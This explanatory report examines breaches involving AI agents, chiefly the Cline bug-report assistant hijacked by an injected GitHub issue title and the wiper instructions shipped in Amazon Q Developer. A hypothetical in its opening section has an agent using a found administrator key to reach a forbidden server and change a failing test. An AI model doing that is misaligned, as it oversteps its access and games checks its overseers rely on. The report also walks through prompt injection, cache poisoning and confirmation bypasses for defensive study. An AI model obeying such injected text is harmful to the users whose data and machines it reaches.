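# Security breaches through AI vendors' own agents: known incidents and what containment requires

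## How an AI agent becomes a way into a company

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database, to take actions in several steps. To fix a bug, for example, it opens the program's files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again. The model is usually the same kind that answers questions in a chat window. During 2025 and 2026, many companies moved agents from trials into daily work. In the same two years, intruders breached several companies through an agent or the service that ran it. Some of the victims were vendors (the companies that build or operate the AI products), and others were the vendors' customers.

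### What an agent holds

A chatbot that only answers questions can give a wrong or misleading answer, but a person has to act on it before it affects a computer system. An agent can act without that person. Anthropic, which sells agents, writes in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* that traditional software waits for a person's input, while an agent makes decisions and acts on them. To do this, an agent needs several things that a plain chatbot doesn't.

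One way into a company is through an agent's credential, a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act there. Many agents use OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account on another service without the password. For example, once the user of a scheduling assistant clicks "allow", the assistant's vendor holds a token for that user's calendar. The calendar system checks the token, but it generally can't tell whether a request made with it reflects the user's wishes, a thief's wishes or a model's mistake.

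The agent also needs a connection to its tools. Many developers build it on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, and the connecting software can have bugs. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in programs that other companies had built on the protocol. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but not yet for many of those it had disclosed privately. The firm did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

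An agent may also have outbound access, which lets it send requests from its environment to other networks, including the internet, and access to private data such as mail, customer records and source code, without which most office agents would be of little use. The danger comes mostly from the combination. An agent with both can send confidential contracts to a stranger in a single request, but it would have hardly any way to leak them without outbound access and little to leak without private data.

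Vendors often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems. Most agents would be useless in a sandbox with no openings, so builders leave some, and the sandbox's security depends on those openings.

The company may not know which agents it has, though all of the above assumes it does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes employees who create their own agents, often at home, and unknowingly connect them to internal work systems, which the industry calls "shadow AI". Axios also cites a Dark Reading poll in which 48% of cybersecurity professionals ranked agentic AI as the top attack vector for 2026, though the poll measures concern, not breaches. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, describes the problem as increasingly one of governing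 what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

### Three routes to a breach

**An outsider manipulates the agent through what it reads.** A furniture shop has an agent that answers customers' emails and can look up any order. A stranger emails the agent and tells it to send him the addresses of the last hundred buyers, and the agent sends them.

The stranger in this example never logs in. He doesn't need a credential, because the agent has one and uses it for him. The breach of the coding tool Cline was similar. An assistant that read bug reports gave an attacker a way to reach the company's release credentials. Such credentials are valuable to attackers because they give access to the release pipeline, the automated steps that build and test source code and publish it to users.

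**An outsider steals access tokens from the agent's vendor.** A start-up offers an agent that summarises sales calls, and four hundred client companies each grant it an OAuth token for their customer database. A thief breaks into the start-up's storage, copies the tokens and uses them to download the databases, while the agent keeps summarising calls.

An attacker who steals the access tokens an AI service holds can enter its customers' systems, however well the model behaves. The thefts through Salesloft Drift, an AI chat service that held tokens for its customers' systems, happened this way. The damage depends on how many tokens the service keeps, how much each one permits, and how quickly someone can revoke them.

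**The agent exceeds its limits while pursuing its task.** For example, an engineer asks an agent to make a failing test pass by morning. The agent finds an administrator's key in an old file, uses it to log in to a server it was never given access to, and changes the test there.

This example involves no outsider and doesn't depend on the agent bearing the company any ill will. The agent had a goal, an obstacle in its way, and a key that could get it past the obstacle. OpenAI's breach of July 2026 is the large case of this kind. Before that breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet, and staff didn't notice for weeks.

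An incident can combine these routes. For example, an attacker may manipulate an agent into revealing a credential and then use the credential directly. Once the attacker has the credential, they no longer need the agent, so fixing the agent's behaviour won't stop the attack.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The furniture shop's problem is called prompt injection. Someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator. It seems surprising at first that this works, because a human clerk who opened the same email would dismiss it.

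A language model takes in a single sequence of text and computes what text should come next. That sequence contains the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the email the agent has just opened and the result of its last database search. Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's, but the training does not guarantee that they always will. To summarise the email, the model has to process it with the same machinery it uses for the operator's instructions, so a sentence in the email could steer the output as an instruction would.

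Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into, say, a search box, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equally strict internal separation between instructions and data. Designers who want one have to build it around the model, for instance by restricting what the agent may do once it has read something from an untrusted source.

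A model that usually ignores injected instructions can still be a poor barrier to attack. As an illustration, if a model has a 99% chance of ignoring each injected instruction and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 100 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better than this.

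Injected text alone is rarely enough to cause a leak. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude AI* describes how researchers at the security firm Oasis chained three flaws in Anthropic's model Claude into an attack they called Cloudy Day. One flaw let them inject an instruction that the user could not see, another let data leave through a programming interface, and the third let a link redirect visitors to another address. At the time of the article, Anthropic had patched one flaw and was working on the other two. A defender can break such a chain at more than one point, which helps because the injection itself is so hard to rule out.

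### Contained and explained

After a breach, the company usually announces that it has dealt with the matter. That can mean two different things, and it helps to test for each separately.

An incident is *contained* when the unauthorized access has ended, the company has revoked the exposed credentials and closed the route, and records establish how far the access reached. Revoking a credential means making it stop working, and it is complete only when somebody has tried the old credential and the system has refused it. This test is needed because a company can easily issue a new key, switch its own programs over to it, and leave the old key valid. Records are needed because a statement such as "We have seen no sign of misuse" is strong evidence only if the company kept full logs and searched them.

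An incident is *explained* when the entry route, the cause, a dated timeline, the extent and the remaining unknowns are public, with evidence that others can check. Someone other than the company can publish this information, such as an outside researcher or a customer who kept good logs.

Suppose a payroll firm discovers that someone has copied a token from its support agent. It revokes the token, confirms that it no longer works, fixes the vulnerability, and works out from its logs that the intruder accessed 212 customer accounts. Then it posts a notice that it has "resolved a security issue". The firm has contained the incident, and the 212 customers are safer, but the notice doesn't explain to other firms with the same support agent how the theft happened. Suppose instead that a researcher publishes the full history of the theft with dated logs, but the payroll firm, in its hurry, revokes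 the wrong token. The incident is now public and explained, but the intruder still has access.

The two tests partly conflict. Publishing the route before closing it shows other attackers how to get in, so a company has good reason to stay silent for a while. During that time, however, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that the breach is contained.

### When the agent belongs to the attacker

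People also use agents to break into companies from outside. Two incidents in 2026 made headlines as AI attacks on AI companies or platforms. The victim's own agent was not the reported way in for either, though both are easy to confuse with the breaches described so far.

At the end of February, the security start-up CodeWall used its agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform that more than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use to search documents and ask questions. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is CodeWall's own account of the attack and also advertises its product. The agent found public documentation for over 200 of the platform's endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no credentials, and one of those was vulnerable to SQL injection. McKinsey's programmers had applied the standard protection to one part of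 the incoming request but missed another. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the entire production database.

This was a conventional web flaw. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, said that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". But the AI platform made the possible consequences worse. The database also held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how Lilli answers, and an attacker could have rewritten them to change the advice every consultant received. CodeWall did not claim to have done this. If someone had, the break-in would have damaged Lilli, but Lilli would not have been the means of entry.

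Lilli does fairly well on the two tests. According to CodeWall's timeline, its agent found the flaw on 28 February, CodeWall wrote to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed all the unprotected endpoints on 2 March, a week before publication. The extent of the breach is less well established. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files as accessible, which does not mean that anyone copied them. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian found the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. A forensic review found no evidence that unauthorized parties had accessed client data, according to Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026). That finding may depend on whether "unauthorized" includes CodeWall, since McKinsey runs a programme that invites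 outsiders to probe designated systems.

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, similarly targeted Anthropic in the autumn as part of the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into internal systems through business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) treats this claim as part of an attempt to play down the incident.

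The two companies describe the extent of the breach differently. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, some about advanced models. Anthropic says the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list.

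By Anthropic's account, the incident is nearly contained. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did while it had access, so any estimate of the incident's extent depends on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders have not seen. In TechRadar's report, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security credited Anthropic's response and said the real measure is independent verification that the paths are closed.

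The suppliers' names and the technical details of the flaws are not public. According to Inc. Russia, the names were withheld for security reasons. This makes the incident a little uncertain to classify. Several researchers said in Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* that they saw a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack, and that seems right on the published facts. But much sales and meeting software now includes an AI agent that holds tokens for its customers' systems. If one of the unnamed products was of that kind, and Cathedral's agents used its tokens, the break-in would belong with the stolen-access cases.

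## Cline: a bug-report assistant and the stolen release credentials

The breach of Cline is easier to classify. The company makes a coding agent, also called Cline, that writes and edits programs inside a developer's code editor. The intruder almost certainly got in through a different agent, which the company ran to sort its incoming bug reports. Much of the evidence is public because Cline develops its product openly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on source code.

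Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue" on a public project, usually to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up a workflow that had Anthropic's model Claude read new issues first. A workflow is a series of automated steps that GitHub runs on a temporary machine when a given event occurs. Cline's ran when someone opened an issue. It pasted the issue's title into Claude's instructions and asked Claude to analyse the issue and respond.

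Cline's settings let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and let Claude run shell commands, which can do almost anything on the machine. A stranger could therefore write an instruction into a title, and if Claude followed it, the stranger's program ran on a machine working for Cline. Cline's account of the incident, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The security researcher Adnan Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project and reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude ran his test program in every attempt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a similar flaw in an example workflow for Google's Gemini. Google has since updated that workflow.

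### The shared cache

The workflow's limited access should have kept the damage small. It could read Cline's source code and write on issues, but it couldn't change the code. The only valuable secret it held directly was Cline's key for using Claude. Other workflows held the tokens for publishing new versions of the product.

Cline also had a nightly workflow, which built and published a test version of the product and had the publishing tokens. The programmer Willison (2026) explains that this workflow loaded its components from a cache that the bug-report workflow could write to. The cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps between runs so that workflows don't have to fetch the same components every time. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch (the principal line of its code) can read from and write to the same cache, even if its developers never meant it to use one. Somebody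 who controlled the bug-report workflow could therefore leave altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and copy its tokens.

As a safeguard, GitHub doesn't let a workflow with so few permissions overwrite a file already in the cache, but Khan had found a way around this. He writes that his method became much faster in November 2025, when GitHub changed how it clears out old files, so the safeguard was already weaker when Cline switched on its assistant about a month later.

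Cline's nightly test versions and regular releases also lacked a boundary between them, because the tokens for publishing one could publish the other. Cline distributes its editor extension through two online catalogues, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single product, and Cline published its nightly and regular extensions under one name. It distributes its command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages, where the nightly and regular versions belonged to the same package. The workflow for regular releases didn't load anything from the cache, but this didn't protect those releases because the nightly tokens could publish them too.

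A reviewer who looked only at the bug-report workflow would have found modest permissions and probably approved it. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to check which other workflows used files that this one could change.

The AI agent made it easier to get into Cline's automation, since a sentence in a title was enough to get a stranger's program running there. Khan and Rizwan both accept that the individual techniques used against Cline were old. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the case with a December 2024 breach of Ultralytics, an AI software project, in which attackers didn't need an agent. They exploited a misconfigured workflow to put code into the project's release pipeline.

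### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private vulnerability reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. He got no answer. On 8 January he wrote to a Cline developer, after another researcher had tried to raise it in the company's Discord chat. On 18 January he messaged the chief executive on X. On 7 February he emailed the company again and received a ticket number.

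Khan published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after reporting them to Cline. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication, and later told him that its response time to the report had been unacceptable.

By then, somebody had already attacked the project. Khan had been checking Cline's public run records and noticed that several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way that matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks on caches. He couldn't tell whether the attacker was another researcher or a criminal, or be sure that they had got in through the bug-report assistant.

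*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) likely answers the second of these doubts. Bargury used an AI investigation tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January (late on 27 January in the eastern United States). Its title contained an injected instruction. The account that opened the issue, whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, changed the title to "user error" and closed the issue about five minutes after opening it. The same account opened and closed further test issues over the next few days. This activity fits well with the odd nightly failures that began on 31 January.

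Bargury also found that the injected title closely resembled the ones Khan had used in his tests. Khan had run those tests on a copy of Cline's project in his own account, and in a later note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he did no overt testing on the real project. But the copy and its test titles were public, and Khan confirmed to Bargury that they had remained so until recently. The attacker probably found the method there, before Khan published his article.

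I say this with some care, however, because another firm, Aikido Security, had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, so a public test copy was not the only source of the idea. Cline had also had Khan's report for almost four weeks when the attacker opened the issue. If it had removed the workflow during that time, the issue would have had no effect.

Bargury concludes with high confidence that the attacker was a bug bounty hunter. The account had probed a test project belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, and the program eventually sent to Cline's users was not malware. Khan has denied that the account was his. The evidence for a bounty hunter seems decent but weaker than Bargury suggests, because the archive shows who opened an issue in January, not who used a token three weeks later.

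### The wrong token

Removing the workflows did not invalidate tokens that a thief might already hold, so Cline began replacing its credentials on the same day, 9 February. According to Rizwan, it replaced the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

Cline's staff checked their work by opening the npm page that lists an organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones. The exposed token was still active but did not appear there. Rizwan doesn't explain why. The token may have belonged to an individual account. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) found from npm's records that the unauthorized release came from an account called clinebotorg. Trying to log in with the old token would have shown that it still worked.

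The next day, 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, that every earlier token was "revoked and no longer valid", and that users didn't need to do anything.

The email was right about npm, but less clearly right about OpenVSX. Rizwan dates the successful replacement of the OpenVSX token to 9 February, the day before the email arrived, while Snyk's timeline shows Cline replacing credentials again on 11 February in response to the warning. If there was a second replacement, the sender may have been telling the truth about both tokens, and the first replacement may have missed more than Cline has acknowledged. Alternatively, the sender may have stolen both tokens earlier and tested only one. Rizwan's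 account omits the email and the mistaken assurance that followed it, and both are public only because Khan published them.

The exposed token kept working for eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. On 17 February Cline sent Khan a correction, admitting that he had been right to suspect the replacement was incomplete and that Cline should have looked into his warning more carefully.

### Version 2.3.0

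At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program to npm. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous regular version was an added instruction that made npm install a second program, OpenClaw, on the same machine. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, according to the official advisory reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Deprecating a version attaches a warning to it but does not delete it, and Plate could still find the files on npm the next day. Cline also revoked the correct token.

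The security company StepSecurity, which monitors new npm releases, noticed much sooner. Its system flagged version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline's earlier releases had come straight from its GitHub workflows, with a signed record linking each one to its source code. This one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record, which was good reason for suspicion even before the system examined its contents. Almost eight hours passed before Cline replaced the release.

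Those signed records also show that Cline came close to preventing the attack. It was already using npm's safer way to publish, in which GitHub obtains a short-lived credential for each run and nobody has to store a permanent one. But Plate infers from the records that Cline had not disabled the older method, as npm's documentation recommends. The stolen token seems to have been left over from a method Cline hardly needed any more.

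StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from the grith.ai blog, treats each download as a separate machine. But automated build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, and some of the 4,000 copies may have been on temporary machines that were deleted minutes later. The download count itself looks reasonable. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the 30 days up to the incident, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. Microsoft's threat researchers also saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

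### What Cline checked and changed

A thief who held the tokens for weeks might have published other versions unnoticed, so Cline audited every release from 21 December to 17 February on npm, the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and the marketplace for JetBrains code editors. Rizwan describes how each channel was audited.

For npm, Cline downloaded the packages from the original exposure period and compared them with its source code file by file. For the two extension catalogues, it matched every version to a labelled point in the source code and to a recorded run of its own release workflows. It checked the JetBrains plugin in much the same way, although that plugin's credentials were kept in a separate project and had never been exposed. It also traced every change on the main branch to a team member or a reviewed contribution. It found nothing unauthorized except version 2.3.0.

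This is a much better audit than the one Cline had described to Khan on 11 February, which covered three channels. For npm, Cline had compared all 41 versions with its source code and had also relied on the fact that authorized Cline accounts had published them. That fact was very weak evidence, because a thief with a stolen token also publishes from an authorized account, as the release of 17 February showed.

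The later audit still has a gap for the nightly extensions. Matching a release to one of Cline's own workflow runs shows that it came out of Cline's pipeline. But the attack put altered files into that pipeline, so a nightly extension built from them would pass the test. A file-by-file comparison would be more likely to catch the problem, but Rizwan mentions one only for npm. There is no sign that any nightly extension was built from altered files. Khan thought the planted cache entries lacked components the nightly build needed, and the runs he noticed had failed. The regular extensions didn't depend on the cache. The remaining doubt is small and limited to some test versions, and Cline could remove it by publishing a file-by-file comparison for them.

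Cline's changes follow fairly directly from what went wrong. It removed the AI bug-report workflows and decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer load anything from the cache. Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials and keeps no permanent token. When staff replace a credential, they must test the old one directly instead of relying on a management page. Rizwan doesn't say outright that Cline ran this test on the npm token after 17 February, though the new rule would require it.

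When Rizwan wrote on 24 February, Cline was still setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with promised response times and somebody watching the security inbox, and was working with outside firms on an audit of its build systems. Rizwan's list of changes did not include Khan's recommendation to publish nightly versions under separate names, with tokens that had no access to the regular product. Short-lived credentials reduce the need for this on npm, but Rizwan announced no equivalent for the extension catalogues, where a token for nightly versions could be used to publish to far more people.

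### How serious was it?

Rizwan calls the impact on users low and writes that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project that poses no security risk. The official advisory also rates the severity as low. However, OSV, the public database that reproduces the advisory, has a second entry for the same release, titled *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026). Bargury thinks the low rating is absurd because an intruder had taken over the publication of a widely used program.

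Part of the disagreement is about OpenClaw, itself an agent, which runs on the user's own computer and can use the command line and read the whole disk. People give it tasks through chat programs such as Telegram or Signal, and it also acts on its own initiative. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, written when the program was still called Moltbot, warned of "massive security risks" for people who chose to install it, but Cline's users had not made that choice.

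Likhith argues that OpenClaw was particularly dangerous to add because it normally runs a background service that restarts with the computer and has access to everything its user does, including passwords and keys. An attacker who controlled it would have a lasting foothold that removing Cline would not eliminate. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia making a similar point, that an attacker who can message such an agent doesn't need to write malware because the agent itself serves as the implant and takes instructions in plain text.

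Plate disagrees, and he seems to be right, at least about what happened to these users. The added instruction put OpenClaw's files on the machine, but it didn't install or start the background service. Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up, but gives no example of an affected machine where it was running. He also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 29 January, but the unauthorized release fetched the latest version, which should have had the fix. Zacharia's warning is conditional, and nothing in the release gave the attacker a way to send OpenClaw messages. Plate thought the attack looked more like a prank.

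Plate told users to remove OpenClaw and saw no need for them to replace their passwords and keys. Snyk, which discloses a security partnership with Cline, advised them to replace any credentials the affected machine could reach. Plate's advice fits the evidence better, but Snyk's is an easy precaution for anyone whose machine holds important keys. Rizwan's statement that no user data was accessed rests on the same kind of evidence as Plate's view, because Cline could examine every file in the release but not the machines of the people who installed it.

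Even if the outcome was mild, Cline did little to make it so. The instruction that installed OpenClaw could have installed any program, with the permissions of whoever was installing Cline. For a developer, these often include access to private source code, cloud accounts and the keys to other companies' servers. A program can copy such keys in seconds, so the clean version published eight hours later would have come too late for most victims. Some victims would probably have had publishing tokens of their own, which the thief could have used to attack the users of their software.

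Cline's editor extension was a larger channel than npm. Cline had announced 5 million installations of its product, and the extension can update itself automatically. The nightly workflow that leaked the npm token also held the tokens for the extension catalogues, and those tokens remained valid until at least 9 February. For more than a week, the intruder may have been able to send a program of their choice to a large share of Cline's users, much as someone else got destructive instructions into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Cline's audit found no unauthorized extension. Either the intruder never obtained those tokens or chose not to use them, and in the second case only that choice protected the users. A "low" rating fairly describes what version 2.3.0 did, but it would be a poor guide to how much effort another company should put into preventing the same breach.

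On 11 February, Cline told Khan that all the old tokens no longer worked, but it had not yet contained the breach. By its own account, it did so after 17 February, when it revoked the right token and completed its audit, though the small doubt about nightly extensions remains. The incident is largely explained, because outsiders can check Cline's post-mortem against Khan's dated timeline and the GitHub archive, but the public still doesn't know who took the token or exactly when.

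## Amazon Q Developer: destructive instructions shipped inside a coding assistant

The program that an intruder added to Cline's release did little harm. Seven months earlier, in July 2025, an outsider had added destructive instructions to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The instructions, written in English, told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS shipped them to customers in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor.

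SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) gives a figure of more than 964,000 installations, which is the total since the extension first appeared in the VS Code Marketplace. Version 1.84.0 was the newest version for only about 31 hours, and AWS doesn't say in its bulletins how many people received it.

### How the text got into a release

AWS develops the extension in a public repository on GitHub. Outsiders can propose changes to the code by sending pull requests, which the maintainers can accept or reject. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically compiled and tested these proposals. Testing a program means running it, so an outsider's code could run on the build machine before anyone at AWS had accepted it.

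That machine also held a GitHub token, which CodeBuild needed to fetch the source code. AWS (2025), in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*, reports that the intruder extracted the token from the machine's memory. The main bulletin on the incident, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), calls the token "inappropriately scoped". It let its holder change the code, whereas a read-only token would have been nearly useless to a thief because the code was public. The release pipeline picked up the changes automatically.

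Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates those changes from public GitHub records. On the evening of Sunday 13 July (UTC), someone using an account called lkmanka58 added the destructive text to what looked like a backup file. Twenty minutes later, the same account changed the extension's packaging script to fetch this file, but only in builds meant for the public. AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

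According to AWS's bulletins, the pull request only got the intruder's code onto the build machine. The intruder then used the stolen token to add the destructive text, so no reviewer had to approve it. The first press report, 404 Media's earlier *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, gave the intruder's own account, which was that they had simply submitted a pull request. Readers could easily conclude from this that AWS had reviewed the text and accepted it. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, summarised the story as "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged."

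The public record doesn't show how the token was stolen. The intruder said the pull request dated from the end of June, but Zenity Labs found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month. The intruder may have used another account. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury writes on his blog mbgsec (2025) that lkmanka58 had experimented with logging in to an AWS role on 13 June, in one of the account's own projects, which has since disappeared. That could have been preparation for the theft.

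### The assistant was to do the damage

The intruder at Amazon got in through an ordinary weakness in the build system, whereas the Cline intruder got into the vendor through an agent. Amazon's agent was involved only in the last step, on the customer's computer.

When a customer opened the extension, the added code would try to start Amazon Q's command-line assistant and give it the destructive instructions. The assistant would then act with the customer's permissions. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the instructions targeted local files, cloud storage, virtual servers and user accounts. If a developer's computer held administrator credentials for a company's live systems, the assistant could have used them, and the cloud service would probably have treated its requests as the developer's.

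The code depended on the command-line assistant, which is a separate program from the editor extension. Customers who had never installed it were probably not at risk, which is another reason not to treat 964,000 as the number of people in danger. (AWS renamed the program Kiro CLI in November 2025; the incident inside Amazon involving its Kiro agent is a separate matter.)

AWSInsider and others call this a prompt injection, but the term fits only loosely, because the assistant would have received the text where it normally receives the user's request, not in an email or a bug report. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside content would therefore have done little to help. The model might still have refused to wipe a computer, but few customers would want to depend on that.

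As with Cline's release, the intruder didn't really need the assistant, because the added code could have run any program the intruder chose. Bargury told The Stack, in *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, that the attacker could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used the affected tools. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard said in the same article that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He is right about how the intruder got in, but the assistant does reduce the work an intruder has to do afterwards, because a few sentences of English are enough and the assistant works out the details on each machine.

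### Why nothing was deleted

AWS's security staff inspected the code and concluded that it "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". However, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentions reports that some users saw the code run without causing harm.

The entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, resolves most of this. According to the entry, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the injected code ran when the extension started, but an error prevented it from successfully calling the assistant. Amazon, AWS's parent company, filed the entry, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217*. So the intruder's code ran on customers' machines but failed to pass the text to the assistant. The security company Wiz gives the same account in *CodeBreach* (2026) and attributes the error to a typo.

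Quinn doubted that AWS could know this, because the text instructed the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the customer's own machine, which AWS cannot read. He wrote before AWS published its explanation, which answers much of his objection. If the code could not start the assistant, AWS didn't need to search customers' computers for signs of what the assistant had done. Outsiders can also check AWS's explanation, because AWS published a hash of version 1.84.0, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone with a saved copy confirm it is the right file. The claim that no customer lost data seems sound.

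### A safeguard or a lucky failure

An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) wrongly credits "safeguards" with preventing the damage. The error matters to anyone deciding whether such a product is safe. A vendor designs a safeguard to stop an attack even when the attacker makes no mistakes. AWS had several, and the intruder got past them.

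The stolen token let the intruder change the code directly, without a pull request that the maintainers could reject. Only public builds contained the added text, so test builds could not have revealed it. The assistant can ask the user to confirm an action, but according to Zenity Labs, the injected code tried to start it with those confirmations switched off. After that, the syntax error was the only remaining protection for the customer's files.

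The intruder told 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the text was "a wiper designed to be defective", planted to see whether Amazon would admit to bad security. The Stack thinks this likely. Bargury points out how carefully the intruder studied the build scripts and imitated other people's changes, and somebody that careful would probably have noticed a broken command. The intruder also had plenty of time to correct a typo, since four days passed between the changes and the release. But an intruder would have reason to say the error was deliberate even if it wasn't. The explanation makes little difference to customers, whose files survived because the intruder either chose to spare them or made a mistake, neither of which AWS controlled.

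AWS could have given the build machine a token that couldn't change the code, or kept strangers' proposals from running automatically, as it now advises its customers to do. Moore adds short-lived credentials and stricter rules about who may change a project's main branch. Asking the user to confirm commands is a weaker protection, even when nobody turns it off. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* that the assistants could run some commands without asking, and that hidden characters could sometimes disguise what a command did.

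### The quiet withdrawal

AWS found the malicious code before the public knew about it, while investigating the CodeBuild flaw that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported, according to its bulletin. Late on 18 July (UTC), the project's maintainers removed the intruder's change to the packaging script. Zenity Labs noticed that this correction had three reviewers, which was unusual for the project. Version 1.85.0 came out less than five hours after the correction, and AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 to prevent further installations.

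These records contradict two early accounts. Toulas wrote that AWS learned of the problem on 23 July and released the fix a day later. Quinn wrote that Amazon found out because a reporter asked questions, but the fix appeared more than four days before 404 Media's report.

AWS didn't tell its customers during those four days. Quinn complained that the faulty version had vanished with "No changelog note. No security advisory. No CVE." The first bulletin appeared at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, about eleven hours after 404 Media's report. The Information argued in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately. AWS's spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record. A former AWS manager told the publication that the silence was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code.

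AWS had a decent reason to keep quiet about the CodeBuild flaw at first, because it could expose other companies' projects too. AWS published its bulletin about the flaw only on 25 July, along with added protections. But it could have told users to remove version 1.84.0 without mentioning CodeBuild. The code was still on their machines, and on 19 July they had no way of knowing that this update was more urgent than any other.

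AWS also changed the bulletin after publishing it. In the first version, AWS wrote that a code modification "was attempted" and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". In the 25 July version, AWS says it distributed the malicious code with the extension. "Attempted" was a poor description because the modified code had already reached customers. The current page gives the date of the update but doesn't show the earlier wording, so customers reading it can't tell that AWS's account changed.

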